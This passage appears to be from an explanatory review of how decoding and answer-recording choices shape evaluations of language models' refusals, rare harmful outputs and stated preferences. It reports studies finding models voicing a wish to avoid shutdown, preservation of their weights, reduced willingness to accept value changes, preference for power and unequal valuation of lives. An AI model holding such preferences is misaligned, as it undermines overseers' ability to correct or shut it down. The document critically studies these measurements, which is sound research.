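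The study also reports the gap between the best and worst single-sample runs, which was 10.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro. That is too large to be ordinary sampling error. With 12,187 questions, a single run has a standard error of at most 0.45 points, so 50 runs should span about 2 points. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as a technical failure in one of them. The gaps for Qwen and Ministral on the same benchmark, 1.3 and 1.5 points, are in line with sampling error.

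Older studies found larger gaps, in models that few people now use. Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 16 to 128 samples per question at temperature 1:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, greedy | Llama 3 8B, sampled | Qwen2 7B, greedy | Qwen2 7B, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.4 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
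| Arena-Hard (hard user requests) | 23.5 | 18.4 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 61.7 |

On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 ranks slightly ahead of Llama 3 with greedy decoding but behind it with sampling. Sampling lowered programming scores the most, probably because one wrong token can break a whole program. This effect is separate from rounding each question to 0 or 1, and it should matter little for a preference question with a one-letter answer. Multiple-choice scores changed by less than 3 points in all seven models tested.

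Greedy decoding can also distort forced-choice studies of preferences. Multiple-choice exams have right answers, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. But preference researchers often choose questions that a model might answer either way, and greedy decoding distorts those most.

An average pass rate can hide a lot of variation between runs. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models obey instructions such as keeping a password secret in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* They ran each test case 32 times on the base version of Llama 2 7B. The average pass rate fell by 12.4% between temperatures 0 and 0.9. At temperature 0.9, the model failed 266 cases every time, passed 224 every time, and gave mixed results on the other 1,205. Greedy decoding would have recorded each of those 1,205 as either a pass or a fail.

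### Refusals

More recent work on refusals is closer to research on preferences, because it measures what a model chooses to do rather than what it knows. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the five replies at each temperature did not all receive the same label.

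| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These percentages depend on the number of replies as well as on the model. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing both labels is 23% in five replies and 64% in twenty. Larsen's overall figure, that 18% to 28% of requests changed label across all 20 replies, would therefore have been higher with more replies.

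More frequent changes did not come with a higher average compliance rate, which was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because the replies were less coherent. The changes were concentrated in certain subjects. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% had fewer than 16 of their 20 replies under the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. A single reply is a reasonable guide to how a model treats a request that it always refuses, but not when the model's policy is unclear.

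Larsen also measured how often one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all five replies at the same temperature. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends a single reply for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures. Both figures overstate the reliability of a single reply, because it is one of the five that determine the majority. If a model refused or complied at random with equal probability, a single reply would match the majority 69% of the time.

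The recommendation of one greedy reply also relies on a narrow meaning of reliability. The 98.7% shows that a greedy reply usually matches other greedy replies, but not that it matches what users see at temperature 1. A model that complies with a request 40% of the time when sampled could refuse in all five greedy replies, and the result would be perfectly reliable by this measure.

Some labels changed because the judge labelled identical replies differently. Among requests whose five greedy replies were all identical, the label changed for 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other requests, this would account for about 51 of the 81 requests whose label changed at temperature 0. The true number could be higher or lower, because requests with identical replies may not be typical.

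### Behaviours too rare for an ordinary test

A behaviour can be almost invisible in a test and still certain to occur once millions of people use a model. If each query has a 0.01% chance of producing it, a test with 1,000 queries will miss it 90% of the time, but 100,000 queries in ordinary use will almost certainly include it. For queries with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance of at least one occurrence is

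$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses this formula and proposes a way to estimate the relevant probabilities. The researchers measure how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. Many queries have a probability below 1% but above zero. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers extrapolate from those.

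For the most dangerous queries, they assume that $-\log(-\log p)$ is linear in $\log n$, where only one query in $n$ has a probability above $p$. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. One query in 100,000 should therefore have a probability of at least about 2%, which is 20 times the highest value the test is likely to contain.

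Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a normal distribution, was too low 72% of the time. An error of a factor of ten is large, but an ordinary test in which the behavior never appears provides no forecast.

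For most of these experiments, the researchers read the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword from the model's token probabilities. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 from sampled replies alone would take tens of thousands of replies to a single query. Outsiders who study closed models and can't see token probabilities would have to pay for those replies. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive in use.

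### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Hosted models often give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The company gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

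The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding has removed the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model's logits come from a vast number of such additions.

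Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences between replies to changes in how many requests the server handles at once. A server processes several users' prompts together in a *batch*, and it splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch, which slightly changes the logits for each prompt. When the company replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The company disputes the common explanation that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because a model's calculation gives identical results when the server processes exactly the same set of requests.

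Other features of a hosted service add to the variation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the reuse of stored calculations and, in models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, changes in which subnetworks are used. The researchers also sent thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds and found that replies diverged at only a small number of token positions.

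These small numerical differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts through four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, varied the other prompts processed alongside them, and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The softmax formula explains most of this pattern, because a small change $\delta$ in the logit gap between two options changes an option's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.02, a probability of 50% moves by half a percentage point, and one of 99% by only 0.02 points.

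Under greedy decoding, a change of half a percentage point in an option's probability can reverse the recorded answer, for example by moving the option from 50.2% to 49.7%. The same change hardly matters to a researcher who counts sampled answers, because the sampling error is far larger. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, similarly states that hosted models' answers at temperature 0 vary only on the few items where two options have nearly equal probability.

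That is a fair description of one-letter answers, but long replies contain many near ties. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical greedy replies for 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Most of the differences between replies didn't change the label. But if a model reasons at length before choosing, an early difference in wording can change its choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature 0.

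Researchers who run a model themselves can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 42 seconds in the repeatable mode instead of 26, or 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version, which can also repeat sampled replies exactly if the user supplies a seed. Companies that serve many customers have less reason to accept a slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why providers seldom offer the option.

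When a researcher repeats a greedy evaluation five times on a hosted model, the spread in the results therefore measures how server load affects near ties between tokens. It doesn't measure how often the model would give each answer when sampled, or how far the greedy rate is from the sampled rate. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that providers can replace a model without changing its name, so runs made weeks apart may not come from the same model.

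## What do these choices do to claims that models want power or survival, or hold coherent values?

Most of the evidence that models value power or their own survival, or value some people's lives above others', comes from forced choices. Some findings depend on how researchers record and combine those choices. The direction of a large preference usually stays the same when researchers record the choices differently, but percentages, preference strengths and exchange rates between goods are much less reliable.

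### Questions written by models

The best-known early evidence that models want power or survival comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions, and paired each question with the answer that would show the behaviour being tested. They reported that larger models expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased the stated desire to avoid shutdown.

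A higher rate of answers that favour power or survival doesn't necessarily mean a stronger desire for either. Suppose a model gives the shutdown-avoiding answer a lead of 0.4 logits on every question, and so chooses it in 60% of samples. If further training triples every logit gap and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 77%. Greedy decoding would give 100% before and after the training. Larger gaps alone can't move an answer from below 50% to above it, so a reversal on the same question is better evidence that training changed what the model favours.

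### Fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the broader claim that large models have coherent value systems. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The prompt ended with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, swapped the order of the outcomes, and pooled the counts. In describing their method, they give no rule for replies that choose neither option.

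They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and its own variance $v_x$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The fitted utilities predicted more of the held-out choices in more capable models, and preference cycles were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

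Cycles can become rarer just because a model becomes more decisive. Suppose a model ranks X above Y and Y above Z, with a gap of 0.4 logits each time. Sampling one answer per pair then produces a cycle 22% of the time. Making every gap ten times as large would cut that to 0.06% without changing the ranking or its relative spacing. But decisiveness alone can't explain the low rate, because a model that always gave the same answer to each pair, but whose answers were arbitrary, would have cycles in 25% of triples. The low rate is therefore good evidence of a largely consistent ranking, while the trend across models reflects both consistency and decisiveness. A consistent ranking on most triples is also compatible with the stricter test by Chawla and colleagues, which found more inconsistency than one noisy ranking would produce.

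Mazeika and colleagues also treat rising confidence as a sign that models have preferences over more outcomes. Confidence is weaker evidence than the rarity of preference cycles, because tuned models can give the same answer in nearly every sample even when asked to pick a random number.

The researchers tested whether the utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were stable by translating the questions, changing the punctuation, rewording the request, relabelling the options and putting a programming problem before the questions. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions, and the correlation across temperatures was above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of samples mattered more than the temperature.

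These checks support the broad ranking more than the close comparisons. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a rewording shifts each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities before and after the rewording would still have a correlation of 0.96, but two outcomes 0.3 apart would swap order about a quarter of the time. A high correlation also can't confirm how strong the preferences are.

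### The defence of pooling both orders

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues use an example to defend pooling answers from both orders. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that models learn to express indifference by answering with a fixed letter, and that pooling correctly records this as 50%. In low-confidence comparisons, the fixed letter was usually A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Utilities fitted to pooled answers also predicted held-out choices better in a wide range of models.

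The car example, like the portfolio experiments, shows that a model can have both a strong letter habit and a real preference. The better fit doesn't establish that the habit expresses indifference, because pooling would also improve the fit if the habit were a plain bias that decides the answer only when the options are close. In that case, pooling would hide small preferences. GPT-4o might value the car at $2,500 or $3,500 and still answer "A" in both orders at $3,000.

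This matters for the fitted utilities because, after an initial round, the researchers' algorithm favoured pairs with similar fitted utilities and few previous comparisons. Comparing these pairs refines a ranking efficiently, but it collects many of the choices that position affects most.

### Exchange rates between lives

The paper's most striking figures are exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get such rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities $N$ of each good $X$ and fitted a curve to the utilities:

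$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two goods have the same slope $a$, the quantities with equal utility satisfy

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = \exp\left(\frac{b_Y-b_X}{a}\right)$$

Like the measure of risk aversion in the portfolio study, an exchange rate doesn't depend on the overall scale of the utilities. But it is an exponential function of the gap between two utility curves divided by their slope, so small errors can have large effects. Suppose the curve for Japanese lives is 0.23 higher than the curve for American lives. The exchange rate is 1.3 if the slope is 1, and 10 if the slope is 0.1. With a slope of 0.1, the model hardly responds to the number of lives, so the rate of ten to one could reflect insensitivity to numbers more than a strong preference for one nationality.

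The direction of the preference doesn't depend on the slope, as long as the slope is positive and the same for both goods, so it is more reliable than the figure of ten. Position and wording could still reverse it if the curves were close together. If the slopes differ, there is no single rate, because the ratio changes with the number of lives. The researchers excluded goods whose curves fitted badly (a mean squared error above 0.05), which helps with poor fits but not with shallow slopes.

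### Power and resistance to change

Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, separating coercive from non-coercive power, and correlated the scores with the fitted utilities. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, which showed no trend with capability. More capable models disfavoured coercive power, with some exceptions.

The opposite signs make it unlikely that decoding settings produced the whole result, but they do not show that models value power for its own sake. The outcomes include receiving $500,000 and becoming the Chief Technology Officer of Google, which confer power but are also attractive for other reasons. A model that simply preferred bigger gifts and better jobs could get a positive score for non-coercive power.

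The researchers also measured corrigibility, which here means willingness to accept changes to one's values. They described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checked whether the model disliked a reversal more when its current preference was stronger. This pattern was more pronounced in larger models.

That trend depends on the strength of a measured correlation, which measurement error weakens. If the true correlation is −0.5, the observed correlation is about −0.25 when half the variance in each measurement is noise, and −0.45 when only a tenth is. Since larger models had more consistent utilities, part of the apparent fall in corrigibility could come from more precise measurement. Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

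### Do models prefer more of what they like?

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ranging from worse to better. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order.

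When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But the share of times a version beat an outside statement rose without a single dip on only 59.5% of the curves. The figures for GPT-5.4 also count against a simple improvement with size:

| Model | No dips, reasoning off | No dips, reasoning on | Significant upward trend, reasoning off | Significant upward trend, reasoning on |
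|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The test passes curves that stay flat but fails curves that dip, so the score depends on how the model's choices are measured. Suppose the probabilities of choosing seven successive versions are 62%, 64%, 63%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. This curve fails because it dips at the third version. Greedy decoding would record 100% for all seven, since each probability is above 50%, and the curve would pass. The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%, but the researchers scored it from log-probabilities, so tiny dips counted against it. It still showed a significant upward trend on 87.4% of curves, more than most of the other models.

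Flat curves might also explain part of the benefit of reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning increased the share of curves without dips but reduced the share with a significant upward trend. Both changes would follow if reasoning made more curves flat. The table can't show how much of the benefit comes from flat curves.

Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that models respond to improvements, since whether a version was better or worse helped predict held-out choices on about 95% of ladders. Their results also count against a precise utility function that carries over to every new comparison. Whether they support the intermediate claim that models have coherent values depends on how many small reversals one tolerates. The 12 outcome categories the researchers kept appear to exclude power-seeking and self-preservation, so the study doesn't directly test whether models want power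 or survival.

### Which tasks does Claude choose?

Developers also use forced choices to study which tasks a model prefers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its pre-release tests, Anthropic describes giving the model two tasks and telling it to complete whichever it preferred. Some tasks, such as "Do nothing", let the model opt out. The researchers used the choices from 75 rounds to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them. They used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a neutral baseline.

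The clearest result was Opus 4's aversion to harmful tasks, 87.2% of which rated below the baseline, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Opus 4 also favoured open-ended tasks and weakly preferred easier tasks, but it had no consistent preference for any topic. The ratings are a better measure of which tasks it preferred than of how strongly it preferred them, because they depend on how many points are transferred after each comparison and on which tasks each task is compared with.

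In another test, Anthropic let Opus 4 end conversations with 850 simulated users, and it most often ended those involving harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content. Anthropic later cited the model's "robust and consistent aversion to harm" when explaining why it was giving models this option in real use. The two tests used different kinds of response and agreed, which makes the direction of the preference fairly secure. Their agreement doesn't show whether the preference is anything more than a result of training to refuse such requests, and Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the behaviours are sensitive to training.

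Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a larger study. The researchers changed one feature of a task at a time, such as its difficulty, and measured the change in its win rate against a fixed set of other tasks. Like the earlier models, Mythos 5 strongly avoided harmful tasks. It also responded more positively to difficulty than any other model tested, although its interest fell for the hardest tasks.

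Like answer frequencies, these slopes depend on how decisive each model is, so they are safer for showing whether a model prefers difficulty than for ranking models by the strength of that preference.

In the same study, Anthropic ranked 3,600 tasks with a 50-round Swiss tournament, which matches tasks with similar records. If every task took part in each round, the tournament made 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4% of all possible pairs. It can separate creative writing from sabotage, but it gives only weak evidence about the exact order of tasks ranked close together.

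### The same tasks in two formats

A small independent replication shows the effect of changing only the response format. It used ten tasks from the Opus 4 card, five of the most preferred and five of the least preferred, and added "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two of these tasks at a time, under five prompt wordings, without having to carry them out. In one format, the models replied freely in up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 nano identified the choice. In the other, structured output forced them to name one of the two tasks.

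Doing nothing was rated zero, and each task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats. The sizes of the ratings differed substantially, and for some tasks the confidence intervals for the two formats did not overlap. The agreement on signs is encouraging but not surprising, because the ten tasks came from the two extremes of Anthropic's list. Tasks near the middle would be a harder test.

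Refusals explain some of the difference in size. In free replies, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which left few comparisons for rating those tasks and made the intervals wide. Structured output produced a choice every time. Free replies also let the models reason first, so the replication can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of forcing an answer.

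The main studies differ in almost every setting that affects an answer frequency:

| Study | Recorded choice | Temperature | Replies | Order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Letter | 1 | 10 per prompt | Both, pooled | No rule given |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Letter | 0 | 20 per pair | Both, pooled | Unreadable replies dropped when comparing versions |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Task the model completed | Not given | 75 rounds | Not given | Opt-out tasks on the menu |
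| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Choice between two tasks | Not given | 50 rounds | Not given | Not given |
| Replication, free replies | Choice found in the text | Not given | Five wordings | Not given | Allowed |
| Replication, structured | Named task | Not given | Five wordings | Not given | Impossible |

### Survival in forced choices and in interviews

In the Mythos 5 card, the evidence on survival depends on what the model was asked. Anthropic had the model choose either a measure that might improve its welfare or a gain in its helpfulness or harmlessness. Continued deployment and preservation of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) were among the welfare measures it chose least often.

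The researchers also interviewed three snapshots of the model from different stages of its later training, with 35 fixed questions and ten interviews per snapshot. The snapshots' answers consistently included requests for Anthropic to preserve the weights of retired models, but none included a request for the interviewed instance to continue running.

These results are compatible. In the interviews, Claude gave up nothing by making a request, while the forced choices made it give up something that its training directly rewards. Together, the results suggest that Claude asks for preservation when asking requires no sacrifice, but seldom chooses it when users would lose something. This conclusion still depends on which gains the researchers offered as alternatives, since the reported rates average over a fixed list of them. Someone who cited only one of the results could overstate it, taking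 the interviews as evidence that Claude wants to survive or the forced choices as evidence that it doesn't much care.

Accounting for the model's reasoning changed some results. In 73% of the replies that chose a welfare measure, Mythos 5 argued that the measure would also benefit users. When the researchers removed every reply with such reasoning, whichever option it chose, the rate at which the model chose to have input into its deployment fell from 74% to 7%, and the rate for learning basic facts about itself fell from 67% to 0%. Counting only the choices would have made both look like strong preferences about the model's own circumstances.

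The filtered rates may not be the true ones. A model may give user benefit as a reason because its training rewards such reasons, even if something else determined the choice. The filter also leaves an unusual set of replies. For example, 74 of 100 replies might choose a measure, with 72 of those mentioning users and only one of the other 26 doing so. Removing the replies that mention users would leave 27, and the 7% would come from the two that choose the measure.

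### Do forced choices create preferences or expose them?

Critics can point out that a model has to answer "A" or "B" even if it has no view. In one free reply in the replication, Haiku declined to choose between Holocaust denial and extremist indoctrination, and denied having a hidden preference between them. Structured output would have recorded a preference anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide" to the two usual options. It still uses greedy decoding, which only hides the variation in a model's answers, though the paper says it reveals genuine propensities instead of noise.

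Defenders reply that free-text answers are distorted too. Developers train models to give polite, balanced answers, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. The preference emerges only across many separate choices, none of which asks the model to state a general principle. Researchers who study human discrimination use comparisons for similar reasons. The human-rights study found that short ratings and full paragraphs can give different pictures of a model, so neither format is a neutral standard for judging the other.

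One way to test forced-choice results is to check whether they predict anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is hard to explain if the forced choices had created the preferences from nothing. However, the open-ended questions also demanded a choice, so the answers don't show that a model would express the preference unprompted.

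Experiments that change a model can also test whether its letter choices match its written answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly by adjusting the probabilities of the answer letters. Agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended replies, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. Its written answers therefore followed the new utilities almost as often as they had followed the old ones, though not often in either case.

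In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky and colleagues (2023) measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between prompts ending with the letter of a self-preserving answer and the same prompts ending with the other letter. They then added this difference to the model's activity as it processed new questions, which shifted both the probabilities of the answer letters and GPT-4's ratings of open-ended replies. Letter choices and written replies therefore depend partly on the same internal activity, but the unsteered model might still express a different desire for survival in each.

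Requiring a model to act on its preferences is a harder test than asking it to state them. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), as in Anthropic's Opus 4 study, the model has to carry out the task it picks, so the choice has at least some consequence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) goes further by testing whether preferences work as motives. The researchers fitted utilities with the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and all 28 sets predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then asked models to write competition entries and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the entry won. If the utilities motivate a model, it should write a better entry when the prize is an outcome it rates highly.

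Utilities can predict a model's forced choices well and still fail to predict how hard it works for the outcomes, a mismatch the paper's subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". A high utility for power or survival is therefore weaker evidence that a model is motivated to pursue them, but the gap doesn't rule out such motives. A model already writing its best entry can't improve it for a more attractive prize, and a promise in a prompt may not affect the model as a real opportunity would.
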